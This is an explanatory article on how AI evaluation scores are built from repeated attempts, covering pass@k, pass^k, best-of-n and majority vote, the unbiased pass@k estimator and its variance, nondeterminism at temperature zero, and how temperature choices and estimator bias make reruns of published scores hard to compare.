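# Pass@k, best-of-n and majority vote: why differing scoring rules make reruns of AI evaluations hard to compare

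## How one evaluation score is built from many attempts

An AI evaluation is a set of questions or tasks, called items, and a method for marking the answers. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish evaluation scores when they release a model, and other organisations repeat the tests to check them. A model may answer the same item correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so evaluators often let it make several independent attempts. They may then average the results, give credit if any attempt succeeds (pass@k), mark one answer picked from several (best-of-n) or mark the most common answer (majority vote). The score depends on the number of attempts and how evaluators combine them, so two teams can test the same model on the same items, make no mistakes, and publish quite different numbers.

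Many papers call an attempt a sample, a trial or a rollout, but some evaluation software uses "sample" to mean the test item.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the choice among them as a weighted random draw. Raising a setting called temperature gives less likely tokens a better chance of being chosen. Even a seemingly minor difference in one early token can change the rest of the reasoning and may determine whether the final answer is right. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the answer should be the same every time.

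In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking an open Qwen model to tell it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

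This happens because computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which its chips add the numbers. The differences are tiny, but when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can swap their ranking, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

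Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines objects that repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives bit-for-bit identical results, and attributes the change to batch size, which varies with server traffic. When the company used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical, which is strong evidence for its explanation. So when outsiders rerun an evaluation through a developer's servers, other customers' traffic affects the answers, and the outsiders cannot control that traffic.

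Yuan and colleagues measured how much chip type, chip count and batch size affect scores by running four small open models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of these settings. In a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard deviation in the 16-bit format was only about one point. The variation disappeared in a 32-bit format, but memory use and running time roughly doubled. They tested no model above 70 billion parameters, so the 9-point figure may not apply to the largest systems.

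*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise also alters the text at temperatures above zero, though less for models whose token probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The noise probably does less harm at these temperatures than at zero, because an evaluator who averages over random draws can average over the noise as well. When Yuan and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model in the 16-bit format on AIME'24, the spread between machine set-ups was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 attempts per problem and 0.4 points with 64.

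### From attempts to a headline score

A single attempt at an item is scored right or wrong, so it reveals little about an item that the model solves only some of the time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to run several trials per item to reduce uncertainty and measure variation. The number of trials depends on custom and budget. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs evaluations independently of developers, testers usually run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, between 8 and 32 times and average the results.

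Some evaluators also repeat attempts to find out whether a model can do a task at all. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes giving nine models ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, 6,390 attempts in all. It reported the share of tasks that each model solved at least once, which reached 55% for the newest models. An average over attempts would have been lower, and arguably less relevant if an attacker can try again.

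An evaluation turns attempts into a published number in two steps. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, part of the manual for the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, calls the first step a "reducer", which combines the several attempts at an item into one score for that item. A "metric", such as accuracy, then combines the item scores into one number for the whole set. The aggregation rule is the reducer. It is easy to overlook because Inspect's default reducer is a plain mean, and the metric is usually a plain mean too. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) instead uses "aggregation" for the step from item scores to the benchmark score.

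To illustrate the middle step, suppose the correct answer to an item is 15, and five attempts give 12, 15, 12, 12 and 15.

- Mean success is the share of attempts that are correct, in this case 0.4. Averaged over all items, it estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With k = 5 the item scores 1.
- Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. With k = 5 the item scores 0.
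- Best-of-n marks one answer chosen from n attempts. The item scores 1 if the chooser picks a 15 and 0 if it picks a 12, so the rule is incomplete until the evaluator names who or what does the choosing.
- Majority vote marks the most frequent final answer; papers write it maj@k or cons@k. Here 12 wins by three to two, and the item scores 0.

The same five attempts by one model have produced item scores of 0, 0.4 and 1 because the scoring rules differ. A rule's name can also mislead. The "mode" reducer in Inspect looks like majority vote, but it takes the most common score, whereas majority vote takes the most common answer. If the five attempts had been 15, 15, 12, 9 and 7, and the correct answer were 15, majority vote would mark the item correct, while "mode" would mark it incorrect because three of the five attempts were wrong.

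### The quantity behind the score

Statisticians distinguish the quantity they want to know, called the target quantity or estimand, from the formula they use to estimate it from data, called the estimator. *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines the target value for an item as the mean of its measurement over a whole population of repetitions, with noise around that mean in any single repetition. In an evaluation with several attempts per item, the repetitions are all the attempts the model might have made, and the evaluator sees only a few of them.

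In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model trained further on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. An attempt counts as correct if the program passes the problem's automatic tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three of the problems with the chance that a single attempt by the 12-billion-parameter Codex succeeds. The chance is 0.9 for adding 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and 0.005, or one success in 200 attempts on average, for decoding a string whose characters were rotated in groups of three.

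Take these chances as exact and treat the three problems as a complete evaluation. The target quantity for mean success is then

(0.9 + 0.17 + 0.005) / 3 = 0.358.

An evaluator has to estimate this number from a count of successes. Ten attempts at the second problem can produce one success or two, giving an estimate of 0.1 or 0.2, but never 0.17. About one time in six, all ten attempts fail and the estimate is 0. The estimator is sound because its average over many repetitions is 0.17, but any one estimate can be some way off. With more attempts, the estimate tends to be closer.

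However, running more attempts does not make different scores measure the same thing. The chance that a single attempt succeeds can be far from the chance that at least one of ten succeeds, even when both are known exactly. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) warns that the same runs can support several definitions of a score, and that a ranking of models under one definition may not hold under another. NIST, the US standards institute, also separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions in its *New Report* (2026), because the two need different calculations of uncertainty. A rerun on the same questions mainly checks accuracy on that fixed set.

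Two teams can also share a target but use different estimators. This rarely causes trouble for mean success, because nearly everyone divides successes by attempts. But the obvious formulas for pass@k have flaws, so Chen and colleagues devised their own and used it with 200 attempts per problem.

### Who repeats evaluations

Regulators are starting to gain the power to run tests themselves. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lists the access the Commission may demand, from an ordinary programming interface to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure.

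Government institutes also test models, sometimes before release. UK AISI says pass rates are the main statistics it reports from its pre-deployment exercises. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates frontier models in partnership with US companies and drafted the practices in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) for both developers and outside evaluators. Independent organisations such as Epoch AI rerun evaluations so that the public can compare models from different companies. Testers can also use a rerun to check their own setup. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing early results with the developer's scores, because a large discrepancy may mean the tester is running a faulty copy of the model.

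Laboratories test their rivals' models to compare them with their own. Chen and colleagues ran HumanEval on two openly available models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and on Tabnine's commercial code-completion system. GPT-Neo scored 6.4% on pass@1 and 21.3% on pass@100. A reader who saw those two scores in separate documents, without the labels, might think they came from different models.

Scores can also differ because of the software that steers the model through the tasks, or by chance. When an outside researcher reran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, using different software from the company's, it solved 30% of them against the company's 48.9%, according to The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*. The gap was larger in 2026 for GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've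 entered the AGI era* gives 99.9% with one software layer and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one. In both cases the testers measured different systems under the same model name. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%, but it saw as much variation by chance when it kept the implementation the same.

When an outsider's rerun produces a different score from the one a developer published, the difference may come from the model (including the software and settings around it), from chance, or from the rule that turned the attempts into a score.

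## The pass@k estimator and what makes it unbiased

The most direct way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at every item and report the share of items with at least one success. Kulal and colleagues did this in 2019 for software that turned pseudocode into working programs. The estimate is right on average but noisy, because each item contributes either 0 or 1. The method also discards information, since an item with one success in ten attempts counts the same as an item with ten.

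Chen and colleagues kept the target quantity and changed the estimator. They made n attempts at each item, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each item before averaging over items. C(n, k) is the number of different ways to choose k things out of n, so C(4, 2) is 6. With 200 attempts per problem, they could estimate pass@k for every k up to 100 from a single set of results.

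### The share of subsets that contain a success

Suppose a model makes four attempts at an item, A, B, C and D, and only B is correct. The pass@2 estimate is the fraction of possible pairs that contain a correct attempt. Three of the six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD) contain B, so the estimate is 0.5. The formula gives the same result by subtracting the fraction of pairs with no correct attempt from 1. The three failures form C(3, 2) = 3 of the C(4, 2) = 6 pairs, and 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

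The estimator is the share of all k-sized subsets of the n attempts that contain at least one success. If there are fewer than k failures, every subset must include a success, so the item scores 1. If k is 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the plain success rate. If k equals n, there is only one subset, and the formula becomes Kulal and colleagues' rule. An item with no successes scores 0 at every k, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the model's true chance of solving it may not be zero.

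An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the target quantity. To see that the pass@k estimator is unbiased, suppose that attempts at an item are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the target for the item is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A subset of k attempts chosen before seeing the results, such as the first k, scores 1 if it contains a success and 0 if not. Because the attempts are independent, its expected score is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same is true of every other subset of k attempts. The estimator is the mean of all these subset scores, so it has the same expected value. The overlap between subsets affects how much the estimate varies but not its expected value.

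Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra. The chance of exactly c successes in n attempts is C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c). The average share of subsets with no success is therefore the sum, over c from 0 to n − k, of

[C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c).

The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, c). Factoring (1 − p)^k out of the sum leaves the terms C(n − k, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − k − c), each of which is the probability of exactly c successes in n − k attempts. These probabilities add up to 1, so the whole sum is (1 − p)^k, as required.

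Software should not evaluate the formula as written. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, and Chen and colleagues warn that numbers of this size make the calculation unstable. Their published code simplifies the fraction first and multiplies it out term by term. One way to write the simplified fraction, which Milletarì and Kundu give, is

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (n − c)/n × (n − c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1).

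When at least k attempts have failed, each factor lies between 0 and 1, so nothing overflows; otherwise the code can return a score of 1 immediately. If we draw k of the recorded attempts one at a time without replacement, the first factor is the chance that the first draw is a failure, the second is the chance that the next draw is also a failure given that the first was, and so on. With ten attempts, one success and k = 5, the product is 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.5, so the item scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

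### The plug-in formula and its bias

A more obvious formula substitutes c/n, which estimates p, into the target 1 − (1 − p)^k to get 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator. For the same ten attempts with one success and k = 5, it gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41 instead of 0.50.

Unlike the unbiased estimator, the plug-in formula is equivalent to putting each recorded attempt back before drawing the next, so every draw has the same 9/10 chance of being a failure. The same failed attempt can be drawn several times and counted as a new failure each time.

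The plug-in estimate is too low on average. For an item with a true success chance of 0.05, the correct pass@10 is 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.401. The table shows each estimator's average over many repetitions.

| Attempts per item (n) | Unbiased estimator, average | Plug-in formula, average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.283 |
| 20 | 0.401 | 0.336 |
| 50 | 0.401 | 0.374 |
| 200 | 0.401 | 0.394 |

The bias arises because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave, meaning that it climbs steeply when p is small and then flattens. Underestimating p therefore lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it. Suppose p is 0.05, k is 10, and c/n comes out as 0 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The average of c/n is correct, but the plug-in scores are 0 and 0.651, which average 0.326, well below the true value of 0.401. More attempts keep c/n closer to p, so the bias shrinks, but slowly. Chen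 and colleagues found that a gap remained even when n was more than five times k.

This matters for reruns because the bias depends on n. If a developer made 200 attempts at items like this one and an outsider made ten, and both used the plug-in formula for pass@10, the outsider's score would be about 11 points lower on average, even with the same model, items and k. Chen and colleagues insist on an unbiased estimator because, without one, a model can seem better simply from being sampled more.

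The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds for a single item, and applying it to a headline pass@1 is a related mistake that pushes the score up. Take the three HumanEval problems that Codex solves with chances 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Their values for pass@10 are almost exactly 1, 0.845 and 0.049, with a mean of 0.631. Putting the mean success chance of 0.358 into the formula gives 0.988, because this assigns the average chance to every problem, including the nearly impossible one. Working out pass@k from a published pass@1 requires knowing how the successes were spread over the items. Microsoft's *Scoring Functions*, the documentation of a public tool for testing AI agents, says that the tool computes the metric for each item first and then takes the mean, which is the correct order.

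### How the number of attempts affects the noise

The unbiased estimator has the same average at every n, but its estimates vary less as n grows. Milletarì and Kundu derive its exact variance (the square of the standard deviation) from how many attempts two randomly chosen subsets are likely to share. For the item with p = 0.05 and k = 10, their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.49 with ten attempts, 0.32 with 20 and 0.22 with 40.

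A simpler approximation appears in the work of Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, who use pass@k to follow models during training. They put the variance at roughly

k² (1 − p)^(2k − 2) × p(1 − p) / n.

Doubling the number of attempts halves the variance, so it takes four times as many to halve the standard deviation. The approximation needs a large n. In the same example, it gives nearly the right standard deviation at 40 attempts, but 0.43 instead of 0.49 at ten. Wang and colleagues recommend pass@k as a low-variance replacement for scoring one attempt per item, but by their formula its variance is lower only when n is larger than k²(1 − p)^(2k − 2). For p = 0.05 and k = 10, this means that pass@10 is the noisier score with fewer than about 40 attempts.

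An evaluator rarely knows p in advance, so it helps to know how large the noise could be. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, calculated the largest possible margin of error by assuming that every item has the p that makes the estimator vary most. The last two columns of the table give their 95% margins in percentage points. The margins in the n = k column follow because each item then scores 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5.

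| Benchmark | Items | n = k | n = 32, k = 16 | n = 128, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 974 | ±3.1 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | ±4.4 | ±2.9 | ±1.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±7.7 | ±5.0 | ±3.4 |
| AIME 2024 or 2025 | 30 | ±17.9 | not given | ±7.9 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that n should be two to four times k. Actual noise will usually be lower than these figures, because models solve many items nearly always or nearly never, and those items add little noise. The advice works better for large benchmarks than for small ones. With only 30 problems, even an n of four times k leaves a worst-case margin of almost 8 points. That margin covers only luck in the attempts, with the questions held fixed.

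The usual way to estimate the noise from the results is to put c/n into the variance formula in place of p. Milletarì and Kundu note that this gives a standard error of exactly zero when an item has no successes or only successes. On a hard benchmark with few attempts, many items will therefore appear to have no uncertainty, even though the evaluator knows little about them.

### Why Chen and colleagues rejected the plug-in formula

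Some papers give the wrong reason for using the unbiased estimator. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) prints the plug-in formula, says that it has "excessive variance", and adopts Chen and colleagues' estimator as the remedy. But Chen and colleagues' complaint about high variance concerned Kulal and colleagues' method of making only k attempts, as an appendix to *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) correctly reports. Chen and colleagues objected to the plug-in formula because it is biased, and they say that the unbiased estimator may have slightly higher variance at first.

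The running example supports these claims. With p = 0.05 and n = k = 10, the standard deviation of an item's score is 0.35 under the plug-in formula and 0.49 under the unbiased estimator. For a single item, the plug-in formula even has the smaller mean squared error (0.14 against 0.24), a measure that counts both bias and noise.

The unbiased estimator is preferable because benchmark scores are averaged over many items. With 164 items like this one, the standard deviation of the benchmark score falls to about 0.03 for the plug-in formula and 0.04 for the unbiased estimator, but the plug-in score is still 0.12 too low. Noise from different items partly cancels, but the bias has the same direction on every item, so adding more items doesn't remove it.

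### Reruns with fewer than k attempts

An outsider may be unable to afford as many attempts as the developer. If the developer reports pass@100 and the outsider makes ten attempts per item, the unbiased formula is undefined because it requires choosing 100 attempts out of ten. No other unbiased estimator exists when the number of attempts, n, is less than k.

An outsider who makes only one attempt per item can't estimate pass@2 without bias. Any estimator must assign some number a to a failure and some number b to a success. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the estimator's average is a(1 − p) + bp, which is a straight line in p. The target is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², which is a curve. A straight line meets that curve at two points at most, so whatever a and b are, the estimator is biased for all but at most two values of p.

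The same reasoning works for any n. An estimator assigns a number g(c) to each possible count of successes c, and its average is the sum of g(c) × C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c) over all c. This is a polynomial in p whose highest power is at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial whose highest power is exactly k. If the estimator is unbiased, the two polynomials agree for every p between 0 and 1, so they must be identical and n must be at least k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives this result from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1950. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) meets the same obstacle in a different problem and calls it the "polynomial trap". The limit predates language-model evaluation. *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016), a paper on predicting how well a classifier will handle more categories, uses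 an estimator of the same form and states the same limit.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that when k is greater than n, even an unlimited number of items with n attempts each does not in general determine pass@k. For example, a model might have a 0.5 chance of solving each item on one benchmark, but always solve half the items on another and never solve the rest. With one attempt per item, both benchmarks produce 50% successes, so the results cannot be used to distinguish them, yet pass@2 is 0.75 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

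The evaluator can add an assumption. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) assume that the success chances of a benchmark's items follow a mixture of Beta distributions, a flexible family of smooth distributions. They fit the mixture to the observed counts and use it to calculate the score for any k. They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 recorded attempts per item, using only five attempts per item to predict results at k = 60. They averaged the errors on two quantities, pass^60 and the mean of pass@1 to pass@60. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, against 13.7 for plug-in formulas. On two collections of mathematics benchmarks with 30 to 53 problems each, the errors were 4.8 and 6.6 points, against 12.9 and 14.8.

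These are large improvements, though the method is less precise on a small benchmark. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with five attempts each, its 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend the subset-counting estimators whenever n is at least k, because those were more accurate in that range in their tests. Singh and Singh do not reject models of this kind, but their proof means that the assumed distribution has to supply the information missing from the counts. An outsider who uses such a model and disagrees with a developer's pass@100 may be disagreeing only because the assumed distribution is wrong.

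Lowering k is safer. Ten attempts per item are enough to estimate pass@k without bias for any k up to 10. The developer's own attempts can provide the same estimate if the developer has published either the estimate or the counts needed to calculate it.

### The matching estimator for pass^k

Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, has an estimator built in the same way. It is the share of k-sized subsets that contain only successes:

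C(c, k) / C(n, k).

The metric and this formula come from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use software tools. Exchanging successes and failures in the earlier proofs shows that the estimator is unbiased and that no unbiased estimator exists when n is less than k. Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula also applies once p and 1 − p are swapped.

The plug-in version, (c/n)^k, has the opposite bias and is too high on average. The curve p^k gets steeper as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The plug-in formula is equivalent to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same successful attempt can be counted several times.

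Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five attempts and the evaluator wants pass^5. The unbiased estimate is 0, because the only subset of five contains a failure. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^5 = 0.33, which is the figure the Microsoft documentation gives for this case. If the agent's true chance of success is 0.8, the plug-in estimate is exactly right, but only because the agent happened to succeed in exactly four attempts. Over many repetitions with p = 0.8 and n = 5, the plug-in formula averages 0.48, while the unbiased estimator gives 1 about a third of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.33. The unbiased estimate is very noisy with only five attempts, and making more attempts would reduce the noise.

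The same tool uses Chen and colleagues' unbiased estimator for pass@k, but its estimate of pass^k is too high on average, and it offers pass^k as a guide to whether an agent is reliable enough for production. Its documentation also gives pass@5 for the four-out-of-five example as 0.99, although the formula on the same page gives exactly 1. An outsider trying to reproduce a score may need to check the code as well as the name of the metric.

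### Attempts that are not independent

Every result so far assumes that the attempts at an item are independent and equally likely to succeed, though that likelihood may differ between items. Suppose a server stored its first answer and returned a copy for each of the next nine attempts. All ten would be right or all would be wrong, and for the item with p = 0.05 the pass@10 estimate would average 0.05 instead of 0.401. Agents create a less obvious risk because they edit files and change settings as they work. If the tester does not reset the environment after each run, a later attempt may build on an earlier one. Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent attempts to future work, and Tironi and colleagues list independence among the limitations of their method.

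Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a cruder violation in *Beyond Pass@k*. Programming benchmarks usually check a program with several unit tests, each checking one part of its behaviour. Jiang and colleagues say that some evaluation code sets n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that pass, so one program with ten tests counts as ten attempts. The results are not independent, because the tests all examine the same program. More basically, passing a single test does not solve the item.

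Their example compares two agents that each submit one program. The first program passes four of ten tests, and the misapplied formula gives a pass@5 of 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252 = 0.976. The second passes two of five. It has only three failures, too few to fill a subset of five, so it scores 1 − 0/1 = 1. Both programs pass 40% of their tests, but the second gets a perfect score because it had fewer tests. Neither program passes all its tests, so each agent should be counted as having one attempt and no successes, which gives a pass@1 estimate of 0 and no unbiased estimate of pass@5.

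Jiang and colleagues then simulated three agents making eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The misapplied formula gave them pass@5 scores of 0.975, 0.965 and 0.959. With whole attempts as the unit, the scores were 0.125, 0 and 0. A score of 0.125 means that the first agent, despite its earlier 0.975, succeeded in only two of its 80 attempts, one on each of two tasks. Each of those tasks scores 1 − C(7, 5)/C(8, 5) = 0.625 and the other eight score 0, so the average over the ten tasks is 0.125.

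The size of that gap depends on how Jiang and colleagues set up their simulation, and the faulty function they tested comes from their own framework. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much the error can affect results than of how common it is. A small trial with a real agent showed a gap in the same direction. On five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt at each, the agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully solved only one task.

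## How the number of attempts and the temperature move the score

Pass@k never falls as k increases, because an extra attempt cannot undo an earlier success. How steeply it rises depends on the items. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) express a benchmark's pass@k as the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k across its items, where p is the probability that a single attempt at an item succeeds.

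### Which items drive the rise

The three HumanEval problems used earlier for Codex show how this average behaves.

| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 1 to every number | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Summing certain odd numbers | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Decoding a string | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.993 |
| Average (pass@k) | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 | 0.998 |

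Going from one attempt to ten raises the average by 0.273, of which the odd-number problem contributes 0.225. The adding problem contributes only 0.033 because Codex usually solves it on the first try, and the decoding problem contributes only 0.015 because it is still too hard. Going from ten attempts to 100 raises the average by another 0.167, with 0.115 from the decoding problem and 0.052 from the odd-number problem. Beyond 100 attempts, only the decoding problem has room to improve.

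An extra attempt helps only if the first k attempts all fail and the next one succeeds, which has probability p(1 − p)^k. This probability starts at 0.17 for the odd-number problem and shrinks quickly, but it starts at 0.005 for the decoding problem and hardly shrinks. From the 21st attempt onward, the decoding problem gains more from each attempt.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) generalises this pattern. It defines an item's hardness as −1/ln(1 − p), the number of attempts that gives about a 63% chance of at least one success. The three problems have a hardness of roughly 0.4, 5 and 200. At any given k, one more attempt adds most to items whose hardness equals k. The gain stays above 37% of its maximum only while k is between 0.16 and 3.15 times the hardness, because much easier items are already solved and much harder ones are still unlikely to be. The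 shape of the curve therefore depends on how difficulty is spread over the items, not just on its average.

A model can also improve at k = 1 while getting worse at large k. Wang, Li and colleagues use this to explain some results of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. The training can bring success closer to certain on some items while making it less likely on others. Suppose a model solves one item with chance 0.5 and another with chance 0.1, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.01. Pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.455. At k = 2 the trained model still scores higher, with 0.505 against the original model's 0.47, but at k = 3 it scores lower, with 0.514 against 0.573. At k = 100 it scores 0.82, while the original model scores almost exactly 1.

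### Why the best temperature changes with k

Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. GPT-J went from 11.6% to 27.7% with the same increase in attempts. The 70.2% figure for Codex comes from the paper's abstract, but the results table gives 72.3% for pass@100.

Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depended on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. For Codex-S, a version with extra training on correctly written functions, they used 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100. They reasoned that a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when k is large because only one attempt has to be correct.

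Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, shows that variety alone cannot explain the shift. If attempts at an item are independent, temperature affects the item's pass@k only by changing p, and a higher p always means a higher pass@k. The best temperature for one attempt at that item is therefore best for any number of attempts. Jeong credits this observation to Slocum and colleagues. So the best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with k only because items respond differently to temperature.

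Jeong gives an example with equal numbers of easy and hard items. As the temperature goes from 0 to 1, the chance of solving an easy item falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.30, and the chance of solving a hard one rises from 0.25 to 0.40. With one attempt, the loss on the easy items outweighs the gain on the hard ones, so the best temperature is 0. With ten attempts, the model will probably solve the easy items anyway, so the gain on the hard items matters more and the best temperature is 0.67.

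| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.425 | 0.972 |
| 0.67 | 0.375 | 0.990 |

The best temperature can also fall as k grows. In another of Jeong's examples, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.1 on a fifth of the items and lifts it from 0.2 to 0.8 on the rest. A single attempt does best at temperature 1, because most items benefit. But at that temperature the items that got worse are the hardest ones, and a larger k gives hard items more weight. The best temperature therefore drops to 0.72 at k = 3 and approaches 0.42 for very large k. Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall as k grows if a higher temperature always brings a larger proportional benefit on items the model solves less often and each pass@k score has a single peak as temperature varies. Jeong ran no models, so the paper does not show whether real models meet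 these conditions.

Orly and colleagues tested four open models on programming, mathematics and reasoning questions, typically making 1,500 attempts per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature zero, the probability p that an attempt succeeds is either 1 or 0, apart from numerical noise. Extra attempts therefore help only through that noise, and pass@100 is about the same as pass@1. As the temperature rose, nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. If p started at 1, it only fell. If it started at 0, it climbed to a peak and then declined as the answers became more random.

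### The hidden maximum in a tuned score

An evaluator who picks the best temperature separately for each k reports the maximum over several experiments, but the label "pass@100" doesn't show this. Chen and colleagues took GPT-J's scores from the better of two temperatures, 0.2 and 0.8, and GPT-Neo's from the best of three. For Tabnine, they report a temperature of 0.4 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

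An outsider rerunning an evaluation might make 200 attempts per item at temperature 0.8 and calculate both pass@1 and pass@100 from the same counts. That is a valid use of the estimator, but the pass@1 score will probably be lower than one from a developer who switched to 0.2 for that score. In Jeong's example, using the best temperature for ten attempts lowers pass@1 by 5 points. In experiments by Orly and colleagues, every fixed temperature scored about 10% below the best possible mix of temperatures at some value of k, but choosing one temperature for each k recovered most of the difference.

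Taking the highest score across temperatures also selects for good luck. If two temperatures are equally good and their scores have the same standard error, the higher score will on average be 0.56 standard errors too high. With 200 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, luck in the attempts gives pass@1 a standard error of at most 0.3 points, so this bias is negligible. For pass@100 the standard error can reach 2.5 points, and the higher score could then be about 1.4 points too high on average. With three equally good temperatures, the highest score could be about 2.1 points too high. Someone who reruns only the best-scoring temperature should expect a slightly lower score, even with the same model and software.

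To reproduce a tuned score, an outsider needs to know which temperatures the developer tried, which one it chose for each k, and whether it chose them using the same results it reported. Even a careful paper can leave some of this unclear. In the Codex paper, one figure shows the 28.8% score and its caption gives a temperature of 0.8 for all samples, while another figure plots pass@1 for the Codex models at 0.2.

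Using one temperature for every k is simpler. Chen and colleagues did this on APPS, a larger set of programming problems, with a temperature of 0.6. They note that a lower temperature could have improved the pass@1 results.

### Models that change places

If two models' scores rise at different rates as k increases, the choice of k can decide which model ranks higher. In the 2021 HumanEval results, Tabnine beats the smallest Codex model on pass@1 (2.6% to 2.0%) but loses on pass@100 (7.6% to 8.6%). The pass@100 gap is fewer than two problems out of 164, so it may be due to chance.

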